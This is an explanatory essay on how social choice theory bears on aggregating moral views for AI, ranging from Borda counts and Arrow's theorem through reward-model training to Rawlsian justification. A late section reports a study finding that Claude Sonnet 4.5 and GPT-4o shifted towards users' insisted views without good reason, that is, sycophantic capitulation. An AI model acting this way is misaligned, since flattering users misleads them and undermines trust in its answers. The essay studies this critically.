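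With three options, the Borda count gives 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each third. Suppose 55 people rank the options A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. B gets 145 points (55 × 1 + 45 × 2), A gets 110 (55 × 2) and C gets 45, so B wins even though 55 people put A first. If C drops out, A beats B by 55 to 45. C's presence changes the winner even though nobody ranked C first and nobody changed their mind about A and B.

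B is a defensible winner because nobody ranks it last, while 45 people rank A last. One could also argue that where those 45 place C shows how much they dislike A. But accepting this argument gives power over the result to whoever draws up the list of options, who is usually an engineer in the case of a car or a chatbot.

Many sets of rankings contain no circle, and majority voting handles those without difficulty. Arrow's theorem rules out only a procedure that a designer could adopt in advance and rely on no matter what the public turned out to think.

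### Rewards for lying

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a related result, published in 1973 and 1975. Under any voting rule that picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, and that allows at least three options to win, either one person dictates the outcome or someone can sometimes get an outcome she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

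The 55 supporters of A in the Borda example have an obvious way to cheat. They can pretend to like B least:

| How people vote | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes honestly | 110 | 145 | 45 | B |
| The 55 move B to last place | 110 | 90 | 100 | A |
| The 45 respond by moving C to first place | 110 | 45 | 145 | C |

The 45 have a reason to respond like this because they actually prefer C to A. But all 100 people prefer B to C, so the two groups' tactics produce a result that everyone thinks is worse than the one they would have got by answering honestly.

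To lie effectively in a vote, people need to know roughly how others will vote. Someone answering crash dilemmas on a website lacks that knowledge and has little motive to lie. A motoring organisation or a cycling campaign might have both the knowledge and the motive if a government announced that the answers would govern real cars.

### Averaging people's moral weights

The best-known plan for turning crowdsourced moral judgments into a working system comes from Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They used data from the Moral Machine. Their method has four steps:

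1. Each voter compares pairs of outcomes. The dataset held 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million people, or about 14 each.
2. A program learns a list of weights for each voter, one for each of 23 features, such as how many people an outcome involves and whether they are crossing legally. An outcome's score is each feature multiplied by its weight, added up. If outcomes x and z score s(x) and s(z), the program assumes that the voter picks x with probability Φ(s(x) − s(z)), where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. It then finds the weights that make her actual choices most probable.
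3. The program averages all the voters' weights.
4. In an emergency, the car scores the available outcomes with the average weights and picks the highest.

The car would use this system only when it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law gave no answer. Averaging in advance saves time, since a car cannot consult 1.3 million models in a split second.

Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once the averaged model is in place. Any rule will accept the highest-scoring outcome if it treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for rising in someone's ranking. The Borda count and most other familiar rules meet these conditions. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends this result to other conditions, but adds that such a system still needs protection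 against people who lie or vote several times.

This avoids the problem in Arrow's theorem only because the averaging step has already removed the disagreement. The car's choices then follow the preferences of what amounts to one imaginary voter whose answers vary a little at random, and such a voter's preferences cannot form a cycle. The decision to average is therefore the important choice of aggregation rule, and the theorem about voting rules does not justify it.

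The published accuracy figures also don't show whether the same minority keeps losing. With two outcomes, the averaged model picked the same one as a Borda count over the separate voter models in 98.2 per cent of 3,000 tests, and with ten outcomes the figure was 95.1 per cent. The averaged model therefore summarizes the separate ones well. But a Borda count with two outcomes is a majority vote, so a system could match it almost perfectly while nearly always overruling the same minority.

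The models of individual voters may also be inaccurate. In simulations with ten features, 30 comparisons per voter identified the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time, and Moral Machine users made fewer than half that many. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless or ill-informed answers to cancel out in the later steps, but that would happen only with random mistakes, not with those most people share.

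### How often does the minority win?

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked what averaging does to a minority. They imagined two groups, each with one set of weights shared by all its members, and looked only at cases where the groups disagree.

Suppose 60 per cent of people care only about saving more people, and the other 40 per cent care only about sparing the law-abiding. If the weight on numbers is listed first and the weight on lawfulness second, the majority's weights are (1, 0), the minority's are (0, 1), and the average across everyone is (0.6, 0.4). When one outcome is better on numbers and the other on lawfulness, the minority wins only if the gap in lawfulness is more than 1.5 times the gap in numbers (0.6/0.4). If the gaps vary evenly in all directions, that happens in about 37 per cent of disputes.

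The general result comes from treating each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. Let θ be the angle between the two arrows and α the minority's share of the population. The average arrow lies at an angle φ from the majority's, where

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

and the minority wins a share φ/θ of the disputes. In the example θ is 90 degrees, so φ is 33.7 degrees and the share is 33.7/90, or 37 per cent. If the groups are further apart, at 150 degrees, φ is 38.3 degrees and the share falls to about 26 per cent. At 180 degrees, where the groups want exactly opposite things, the minority never wins.

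The minority always gets less than its 40 per cent share, and it does worst when it disagrees most with the majority. Whether this is unfair depends on what it is compared with. If people voted on each case separately, the majority would win every dispute by 60 to 40, so the minority does better under averaging than under ordinary voting, as long as everyone reports their views honestly. The word "tyranny" fits the results when people misreport their views.

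Feffer and colleagues proved that, whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can misreport its own so that the average matches its true view. In the example, the majority would claim weights of about 0.75 for numbers and −0.67 for lawfulness, as if it wanted the car to spare lawbreakers. The negative weight cancels the minority's contribution (0.6 × −0.67 + 0.4 × 1 ≈ 0), so the car gives lawfulness no weight.

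This is also a stable outcome, because neither group can improve its position by changing its report. Whenever a stable outcome exists, the majority wins every dispute. With a 40 per cent minority, a stable outcome exists only if the angle between the groups is below about 138 degrees. At larger angles, each group always has a reason to change its report in response to the other's.

The model is simple, and some of its assumptions are doubtful. Real groups are not uniform, and Moral Machine users picked outcomes instead of reporting weights directly. Feffer and colleagues argue that members of a group need not coordinate as long as each knows the group sizes and the direction of the average. But one person among a million hardly moves an average, so few would bother to work out which false answer would help them most. The result is mainly a warning about consultations in which organised groups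 can tell their members how to answer.

### Preference training is also a vote

When raters want different things, preference training has to combine their views, as an election does, because the reward model gives each answer a single score. This is easy to miss because developers describe the reward model as an estimate of how good each answer is.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the standard method's reward model ranks answers by their Borda count when "hidden context" varies. Borda count here means an answer's average chance of beating another answer picked at random. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data, such as her income, her religion or the instructions she received.

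*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a reward model that fits the data as well as possible ranks answers in the order of their actual average win rates. The average win rate such a model predicts for each answer equals the actual one, and an answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate.

Suppose A, B and C in the Borda example are answers to the same request, and raters compare each pair equally often. Fitting the usual formula gives B a score about 0.53 higher than A's. The model therefore predicts that 63 per cent of people prefer B to A (1/(1 + e^(−0.53))), but only 45 per cent do. No single set of scores can reproduce all three win rates, and the fitted predictions are off by about 18 percentage points for each pair.

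Training then magnifies the gap. In the idealised theory, it multiplies each answer's probability by e^(kr), where r is the answer's score and k measures how strongly developers train the model towards high scores. If k is 5 and the original model gave A and B equally often, the score gap of 0.53 means the trained model gives B about 14 times as often as A (e^(5 × 0.53)).

A step that looks like data cleaning can reverse the result. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace a split among raters with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat in a majority vote. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, so A now comes first, even though the raters' opinions haven't changed.

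Near-copies can also change the result of a Borda count. Suppose A beats B when they are the only options, and C is a slightly clumsier wording of B. Adding C can make B win, because every rater ranks B above C but only some rank A above C, so B gains more points. Language models produce many paraphrases, and how many versions of each answer reach the raters depends partly on chance in sampling. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide how to measure closeness.

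It is debatable whether the Borda count suits a chatbot. It tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That may be sensible for a product everybody uses, though critics complain that it rewards blandness. It also does little to protect a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training teaches it to mention them less. This saves the majority a little reading time, but poorer students may miss information they need to afford college.

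The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. Real reward models have neither, which creates a different problem.

### Losing when everyone agrees

A reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it works from features that answers share. Changing the weight on one feature changes the scores of many answers. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. It tests this case against two axioms, conditions that any reasonable rule should meet.

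Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce the ranking that matches the majority's choice on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it. The standard way of fitting scores can violate both requirements even when it learns from every rater's complete ranking, and so can a broad family of similar methods.

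A single set of weights must fit all the comparisons at once. The fit improves most when the model gets the common or lopsided comparisons right, so it may fit others poorly, much as a straight line drawn through scattered points may pass well below one of them. If a unanimous preference concerns features that matter little to the overall fit, the model can get it backwards.

Real raters rarely agree unanimously, and the proof shows only that such failures are possible. They still matter because every standard voting rule avoids them. Halpern and colleagues add that later work found the same failure in more flexible reward models, so using a bigger model won't necessarily fix it.

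Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both axioms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the rule builds a ranking from the top down. For each place, it picks the answer with the best Copeland score, as long as some set of weights could still produce the ranking so far and no answer is placed above one that everybody prefers. The rule needs complete rankings, which contain far more information than developers normally collect. It also fails another axiom, separability, which requires that if the rule gives two groups of voters the same ranking separately, it gives that ranking when the groups are combined.

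*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a more practical method that accepts incomplete rankings and data with majority cycles. The method violates the two axioms less often than the standard model, but it still sometimes violates them.

### How much welfare can a method lose?

Axioms show whether a method can go wrong, but not how much harm results. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures that harm by users' average welfare. A method's distortion is the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average, and a distortion of 2 means the average could be half of what was achievable.

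Some loss is unavoidable when each person makes only one comparison. Suppose 20 per cent of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 80 per cent value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A's average value is 0.20 and any other answer's is 0.08, so A is 2.5 times as good.

The comparisons do not reveal this. Suppose people choose an answer worth u over one worth v with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u − v))), where β measures how closely their choices follow their preferences. With β = 5, the minority chooses A 99 per cent of the time and the majority chooses it 38 per cent of the time. The minority cares ten times as much, but its choices are only about four times as far from an even split. Together, the two groups choose A almost exactly half the time (0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 ≈ 0.50). Every other pair also splits evenly, so no method could pick out A from the data.

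Gölz and colleagues proved that, with one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This limit is about 1.1 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10. It gets worse as people's choices become more reliable because people reveal how little they care partly by hesitating. Perfectly decisive raters would reveal nothing about the strength of their preferences.

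The standard method of preference training does worse than this minimum, and for large β its worst case is at least about twice as bad. Developers also keep the trained model close to the original one, and under that constraint the distortion can grow exponentially with β. For example, most comparisons may involve an answer that the original model almost never gives. The scores then fit that answer well but may put the others in the wrong order, even though the trained model can realistically choose only from those others. This failure requires a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the model tends to give, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get without one.

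A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. It looks for the mix of answers that does best in head-to-head comparisons against its strongest rival, without using scores. In the town's majority cycle, it would choose each rule a third of the time. But its guarantee covers only average welfare in the worst case. If 55 people rank A, B, C and 45 rank B, C, A, Nash learning chooses A every time because A beats each rival by 55 to 45, so the 45 always get their last choice.

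### Ways out and what they cost

Mathematicians have proved all of these limits, but some cover nearly every method and others only one:

| Limit | Methods it covers | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow's theorem | Every rule that turns rankings of three or more options into a group ranking | Limits on how people disagree, or information beyond rankings |
| Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem | Every voting rule with three or more possible winners, no dictator and no use of chance | Limits on how people disagree, or some uses of chance |
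| The minimum distortion found by Gölz and colleagues | Every method that gets one comparison from each person | More questions per person |
| Less than proportional influence, as Feffer and colleagues found | Averaging people's weights | A different rule, such as picking a voter at random |
| The violations found by Ge and colleagues | Fitting scores from shared features by the usual methods | A rule designed to meet the axioms |

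Changing the method is enough to deal with the last two limits in the table. Dealing with the others requires changing what people may disagree about, what they must report, or what the system must deliver.

Arrow's theorem assumes that people might submit any rankings, but some limits on how they disagree rule out majority cycles. Suppose people are choosing how many feet a car should leave when it passes a cyclist, and each person has a favourite distance and likes others less the further they are from it. The median favourite, with half the people on each side, then beats every other distance in a majority vote. If the rule picks the median, nobody can gain by lying about their favourite.

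This works only for questions whose possible answers can be ordered along a single line. Once the car must also decide how fast to pass and how long to wait, cycles can return. If the median of each weight is taken separately, an individual still gains nothing by lying, but a group acting together can. Feffer and colleagues also point out that when there are two groups and everyone within each group agrees, such a median always gives the majority its way, even if everyone is honest.

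The answers a chatbot could give its users can rarely be ordered along a single line, but some are closer to each other than others. Most research on voting and AI ignores these distances and treats the answers as an unstructured list, according to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), which takes the distances into account.

**Measuring strength of preference.** Arrow's theorem applies to rankings. If people could report how much better one option is than another, on a scale that meant the same for everyone, a designer could add up the scores without producing a cycle. Such a scale is hard to find, because one person's 8 out of 10 may be another's 6. People can also exaggerate their scores, and Gibbard proved a broader theorem that extends the problem of strategic voting to scoring.

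Developers could learn more about how strongly people feel without asking for numerical ratings. With only one comparison per person, they canndistinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between two passionate camps. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strongly she feels.

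A designer who knew how strongly everyone held their preferences would still have to decide how to combine them. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Adding people's welfare ranks the two answers equally, but multiplying it favours the first (2 × 2 = 4 against 3 × 1 = 3). Choosing between adding and multiplying is a moral decision about how much equality matters.

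A machine could pick one person at random for each decision and do what that person would want. This procedure, called random dictatorship, gives a 40 per cent minority its way in 40 per cent of disputes, and nobody has a reason to lie about their preferences. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem does not apply because it covers only rules without chance.

Feffer and colleagues list objections to the method. Economists have called it unattractive because it leaves too much to luck and ignores everyone except the person picked. It seems especially unsuitable for momentous decisions, probably including whom a car should endanger. Two cyclists in identical situations could be treated differently for no reason related to either of them. The person picked might also hold a view that nearly everyone finds abhorrent. These objections matter much less for a chatbot suggesting a wedding toast, where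 some randomness would even make the answers more varied.

A developer can also estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score, as Siththaranjan and colleagues propose. They tried this on data that combined raters told to prefer helpful answers with raters told to prefer harmless ones. The ranges revealed where the two aims conflicted, although the data didn't label which instruction each rater had been given. A developer can use a wide range to detect disagreement, but still has to decide how to handle it.

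Other systems train several reward models for different groups, show users a selection of answers, or adapt to each user. Each person can then get answers closer to what she wants, but she may hear only views she already holds. Halpern and colleagues cite calls to limit how far personalisation should go. People also disagree about where to set that limit, and it has to be the same for everyone.

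## What would make a rule acceptable to people who disagree about morality?

Even a perfect method of combining moral views would show only what people think. People who disagree with the result would still need a reason to accept it. Political philosophers have proposed several such reasons for laws and governments, and some have recently applied them to AI.

To test these proposals, suppose a woman with terminal cancer asks an AI assistant whether it would be wrong to end her life with a doctor's help, and how she could arrange it. Canada and the Netherlands permit assisted dying under certain conditions, but most countries forbid it. Some people see it as a last act of self-determination, and others see it as killing. The assistant has to respond somehow, even if only by refusing to discuss the subject.

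### Why a count of opinions is not enough

If 70 per cent of the public approve of assisted dying, it doesn't follow that assisted dying is right. Anyone who wants the assistant to follow the majority has to add a premise, for example that majorities are usually right about morality or that people are entitled to settle the matter together.

Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that people's preferences carry little authority on their own. People sometimes want things that harm them, and some want to harm others. They also have preferences about other people's lives, including their sexuality, and a system that counted those preferences could restrict other people's freedom. People who have had hard lives may also learn to expect little. If the woman with cancer says she doesn't want to be a burden, she may mean it, or she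 may have adapted to poor care.

A designer could count only the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed. This would exclude preferences based on factual mistakes, but a well-informed person can still wish somebody harm.

### The moral choices inside a procedure

A developer who leaves moral questions to the public still has to make moral choices. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish moral aggregation, which weighs the considerations that bear on a decision, from social aggregation, which combines different people's judgments. They argue that social aggregation only relocates the moral choices that developers often hope to avoid by using it, because someone must still decide whose views count, how to measure and weigh them, and which procedure to use.

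Their main example is a platform that must decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", the photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. They score each option on three considerations:

| Consideration | Remove the photograph | Leave it up |
|---|---|---|
| It shows a naked child | + | − |
| It is in the public domain | Neutral | + |
| It is historically important | − | + |

Removing the photograph gets one plus and leaving it up gets two. Leaving it up is the only acceptable option if the rule requires at least two pluses, but neither option is acceptable if the rule excludes anything with a minus. A public vote on every entry in the table would not decide which of these two rules to use.

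The assistant's developer faces similar choices. It could consult all adults, or give more weight to doctors, disabled people and the terminally ill. It could ask whether assisted dying should be legal, or whether an assistant should explain how to get it, and many people might say yes to one and no to the other.

Some decisions may not be the public's to make. Baum and Slavkovik discuss a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called liberalism, which leaves certain matters to the individual. For example, someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want her phone to block it, and a setting based on everyone's average opinion would override her on a matter that concerns only her. Sen proved that no procedure can guarantee this condition together with some other reasonable ones. People also disagree about which matters are private. Supporters of assisted dying say that the choice is private in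 this sense, while opponents reply that it involves a doctor and may change what other patients feel they ought to do. Putting that disagreement to a vote would assume that the public has a say in the matter.

### Can a fair procedure give a rule authority?

People who lose a fair election can accept the new law as binding while still thinking it mistaken. A fair procedure may therefore give a rule authority without showing that the rule is right. Baum and Slavkovik's argument doesn't refute this. They ask developers to state their assumptions and keep them open to scrutiny and revision, but they don't reject social aggregation. Their argument does show that a procedure needs its own moral defence. This defence may be easier to give than a defence of the outcome, because people who disagree about assisted dying may still agree that everyone should have one vote and that the losers may campaign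 for a change.

In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three current methods of training AI, namely crowdsourcing, preference training from human feedback, and written constitutions. They argue that on questions where reasonable people disagree, none of these methods gives enough reason to think an AI's answer is correct, or makes it politically legitimate.

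The comparison with elections supports their point about legitimacy. Voters know they are choosing a government, know who else may vote, and can vote the government out. Visitors to the Moral Machine website were not choosing how real cars would behave, and the public cannot vote out the raters who compare a chatbot's answers. LaCroix thinks alignment requires continuing institutions through which the people affected can contest and change a system's objectives. But even good institutions need limits, because a fair vote to give an unpopular minority worse medical advice would not make that advice acceptable.

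### Agreement for different reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls sought political principles that people could accept from within their own moral and religious views. He started from what he called the fact of reasonable pluralism, that free people who reason carefully will keep disagreeing about how to live. He held that political power is legitimate only under basic principles that all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. Public justification means justifying a principle to people in terms they can accept. People with different outlooks have an overlapping consensus when they endorse the same principle, each for their own reasons and not merely as a truce. For example, a Christian may support religious freedom because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because he thinks the state should stay out of religion.

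Gabriel argues that even a developer who had discovered the true moral theory could not prove it to everyone, so building it into a powerful AI system would impose it on people who reasonably reject it. In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he adds that AI used in society's main institutions must meet a standard of public justification.

A country's shared principles of justice are one possible starting point. Americans have already criticised parole algorithms for departing from the ideas of fairness behind their justice system. But Gabriel thinks AI also needs principles with worldwide support, because some societies agree on oppressive practices, decent societies still come into conflict over what is right, and AI, like the internet, may be hard to divide along national borders.

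A 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics reported convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus allows people to support the same principles for different reasons, but the documents also differed on what the principles meant. "Fairness", for instance, can require only that a system be unbiased, or also that its benefits be shared fairly. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that it may be premature to speak of an overlapping consensus on AI.

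Rawls required agreement only from reasonable people, meaning those who seek fair terms of cooperation and accept that careful thinkers can disagree. The debate over assisted dying shows why it matters who counts as reasonable. Excluding a believer who wants the law to reflect the sanctity of life makes it easier for the others to agree, but the believer then has no reason to respect their agreement. If nearly everyone is included, they may agree on nothing specific enough to be useful.

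In 1997 Rawls and five other philosophers urged the US Supreme Court to recognise a constitutional right to assisted suicide, arguing that people may make such momentous decisions according to their own convictions. The Court unanimously upheld the state bans. Both the philosophers and the judges gave reasons that did not depend on any religion, so public justification did not settle the matter.

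It may do better at settling how the assistant should behave. Many people on both sides could accept an assistant that describes the law accurately, mentions palliative care and does not push the woman towards either choice. Telling her how to contact a clinic would be harder to justify to everyone, because some opponents would see that as helping to kill her.

### Human rights as a minimum

Human rights are perhaps the best candidate for a worldwide overlapping consensus. Gabriel notes that African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain justifications for them. Some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights have worked well in practice.

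Choosing which rights to build into an AI system is difficult. Negative rights, such as the right not to be attacked, have wide support but give designers little guidance on what a system should try to achieve. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, give more guidance, but fewer people accept them. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what they require of an AI assistant. The philosopher Henry Shue described rights as protection against "standard threats", which can change over time. If AI creates new threats of this kind, people may need protections that existing declarations do not include.

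Human rights law leaves most of the question of assisted dying open. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2002 that the right to life does not include a right to die, and that Britain could keep its ban. In 2011 it accepted that deciding how and when to die is part of a person's private life, but it left states wide freedom to regulate assisted dying. A country can therefore permit or prohibit it under the same treaty.

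Almost any minimum based on human rights would still forbid an assistant from encouraging disabled users to think about dying. But it would not determine how the assistant should answer the woman's moral question, or whether it should help her find a doctor. Adding more rights to the minimum would give more guidance but lose some of its supporters.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would occupy or what moral beliefs they would hold, so nobody could favour their own side. Rawls thought they would choose to protect whoever ended up worst off. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise average welfare, since each of them might turn out to be anyone.

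Rawls's and Harsanyi's reasoning can lead to different choices. Suppose four people harvest 4, 8, 12 and 16 trees, and an AI can help either the weakest harvester gather 4 more or the strongest gather 10 more. Rawls's reasoning favours the first option, which raises the lowest harvest to 8 and the average to 11. Harsanyi's favours the second, which leaves the lowest at 4 but raises the average to 12.5.

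Gabriel expects that people behind the veil of ignorance would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would want opportunities for human control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. Under a strong version of this last principle, an AI would not count as aligned unless it benefited the world's worst-off people first.

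### What people chose in the experiments

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested part of this idea with 2,508 people recruited online. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees with an AI assistant's help. The other three members were bots, although in most of the studies participants believed the bots were people. The four positions ranged from very unproductive to very productive.

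Participants chose one of two principles for the assistant. It could collect trees for the most disadvantaged players, or it could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players who already had the most. Some participants knew their position when they chose. The others chose behind the veil and learned their position afterwards.

| Study | Participants | Version of the task | Effect of the veil on the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged |
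|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Described in words and charts | 9.3 times higher |
| 2 | 890 | The same, with a larger sample | 2.6 times higher |
| 3 | 891 | Played as a real-time game | 2.2 times higher |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 times higher |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No detectable effect |

The large figure in the first study is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6. The second study gives a better idea of the effect's size. If half the people who knew their position had chosen to help the disadvantaged, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that about 72 per cent of those behind the veil did so (2.6/3.6).

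In the fifth study, participants saw charts of the outcomes but no description of the principles. The study detected no effect of the veil, though it was small and may have missed one. Even so, the result suggests that the words "most disadvantaged" caused some of the effect in the other studies. If so, whoever words the principles has some influence over what people choose.

Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new random position and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. The most interesting participants were those whose principle had helped them the first time but would not help them in their new position. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen from behind the veil to help the disadvantaged kept that choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen to collect the most trees, the veil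 made little difference, with 29 and 33 per cent keeping their choice.

This seems to fit Rawls's prediction that people would stand by their principles once they learned who they were, although the two groups probably chose for different reasons. Disadvantaged participants who knew their position stood to gain from the principle that helped them, so many may have picked it out of self-interest and dropped it when their interests changed. Participants behind the veil couldn't choose that way because they didn't know their position. The veil may therefore have removed selfish choices without making anyone fairer. That could be enough for a designer who wants principles that people will still support when their circumstances change.

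Participants' explanations suggest that fairness influenced their choices. In the first study, mentioning fairness accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent and political views for less. However, participants gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally call that fair. In the fourth study, the veil had an effect even though participants knew that only bots would lose out, so concern for other people can't fully explain the effect.

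The experiments also offered only two principles. Weidinger and colleagues cite earlier laboratory research in which people supported a mixture of guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then trying to raise the total.

The veil is harder to apply to assisted dying. The participants all wanted trees and disagreed only about who should get them. People disagree about whether assisted dying is a benefit at all, so a veil that hid only their state of health would not resolve the dispute. Behind Rawls's veil, which also hides their moral beliefs, they might choose a rule that let each patient follow her own convictions, with strong safeguards in case they turned out to be a patient whose family wanted her to die. But someone who believes that assisted dying is killing would say that this method ignores the most important consideration.

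### Fair treatment of claims

Developers often want an AI either to follow its user's intentions or to be helpful, honest and harmless. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that both aims give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and too little weight to the need to justify the system to the people it affects. They propose that AI should follow principles produced by a fair process, and that alignment means treating people's claims fairly. A claim, in the usual philosophical sense, is something a person can rightly demand, not just something she wants.

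*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* similarly says that the principles should come from fair public deliberation, that people should actively endorse them, and that they may vary with local customs and the activity. A hospital's assistant could therefore discuss assisted dying differently from one that helps children with homework.

*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on the work of the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If two people need something that only one can have, and one has a claim twice as strong as the other's, a weighted lottery could give the person with the stronger claim a two-in-three chance. Picking a voter at random, by contrast, gives everyone the same chance however much they have at stake.

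The woman with cancer has a strong claim to accurate information about her options, and disabled people have a strong claim that assistants should not present death as a solution to disability. It is less clear whether a stranger who opposes all assisted dying has any claim on how the assistant answers the woman. If he merely dislikes what other people do with their lives, he probably has none. But he would say that he is defending her against a serious wrong, and people disagree about whether it is one. Comparing claims helps explain why the woman's interests matter more than a stranger's discomfort, but people would still need a fair process to decide whether his objection is more than discomfort.

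### Keeping the disagreement in view

Some political theorists think that seeking consensus is a mistake. Chantal Mouffe, for example, has argued that every consensus excludes somebody, and that democracy should let opponents contest it openly. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* makes a related argument about AI assistants. An assistant that agrees with every user may express a wide range of values across its conversations, but each user hears only her own values.

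According to the paper, assistants should say when a view is one of several reasonable ones, point out conflicts with other views, and change their position only for a reason, not because the user insists. An assistant that did this would tell both a supporter and an opponent of assisted dying what the other side thinks, and it would not switch sides because one of them became annoyed.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 short conversations and GPT-4o, an older model, on 100 of them. In each conversation, a user made a claim that involved values and then insisted on a stronger version without giving a new reason. Claude moved towards the user 73 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 81 per cent. Human coders judged that only 18 per cent of Claude's changes of position, and 11 per cent of GPT-4o's, rested on a good reason.

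The models seemed to give in easily, but the test probably exaggerates how often. A third of the users' original claims were broadly correct, so moving towards the user's view was not always a failure. Coders also had to count a change as capitulation when its basis was unclear, which would tend to make the capitulation figures too high, although the paper describes them as a lower bound. Users never gave a new reason, so a model could change its answer for a good reason only by producing that reason itself.

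Deciding what counts as a good reason is also a problem. According to the paper, a strict coder might accept only peer-reviewed evidence, while another might also accept lived experience or moral intuition. If the woman says she watched her mother die in pain, one coder could call it a new reason and another could call it pressure.

Being open about disagreement works better when an assistant is talking than when it must act. The assistant can describe several views of assisted dying, but it must still decide whether to help the woman contact a clinic. Describing the views is not neutral either, because a patient who has already made up her mind may see repeated reminders of the other side as an attempt to stop her.

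### A different machine for each community

*Crowdsourcing a Moral Machine in a Pluralistic World* (2023) argues that people can understand a machine as acting morally only from within a particular moral perspective, so driverless cars should behave differently in different contexts rather than follow a uniform global standard. It proposes using the Moral Machine's regional results only as a first step towards fuller public deliberation.

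Sołoducha (2022), in *Analysis of the implications of the Moral Machine project*, connects this idea to trust. He expects people to distrust a universal morality that designers impose on them, so he proposes a separate pattern of decisions for each cultural cluster. He adapts Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought harder. But the quick choices people made in the Moral Machine are a poor guide to what they would want after more thought. Sołoducha also cites a 2017 finding that 78 per cent of Americans feared using driverless cars, but this is weak evidence for his proposal because it doesn't show that they wanted cars with American values.

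There is a good argument for some local variation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* warns that when companies use one model around the world, raters' preferences may determine how it treats people quite unlike the raters. An assistant also has to account for local law, since advice that is accurate in Amsterdam could be dangerously wrong in Warsaw.

Following local morality is riskier. Moral Machine users in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more, so a car that followed local opinion would protect poor people least where inequality was greatest. The boundaries between clusters are also awkward. France is in the Southern cluster and Germany in the Western one, so a car would have to change its priorities when it crossed the border between them. Gabriel rejects the view that whoever governs a territory may decide how AI behaves there, and he would keep some limits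 even on practices with wide local support.

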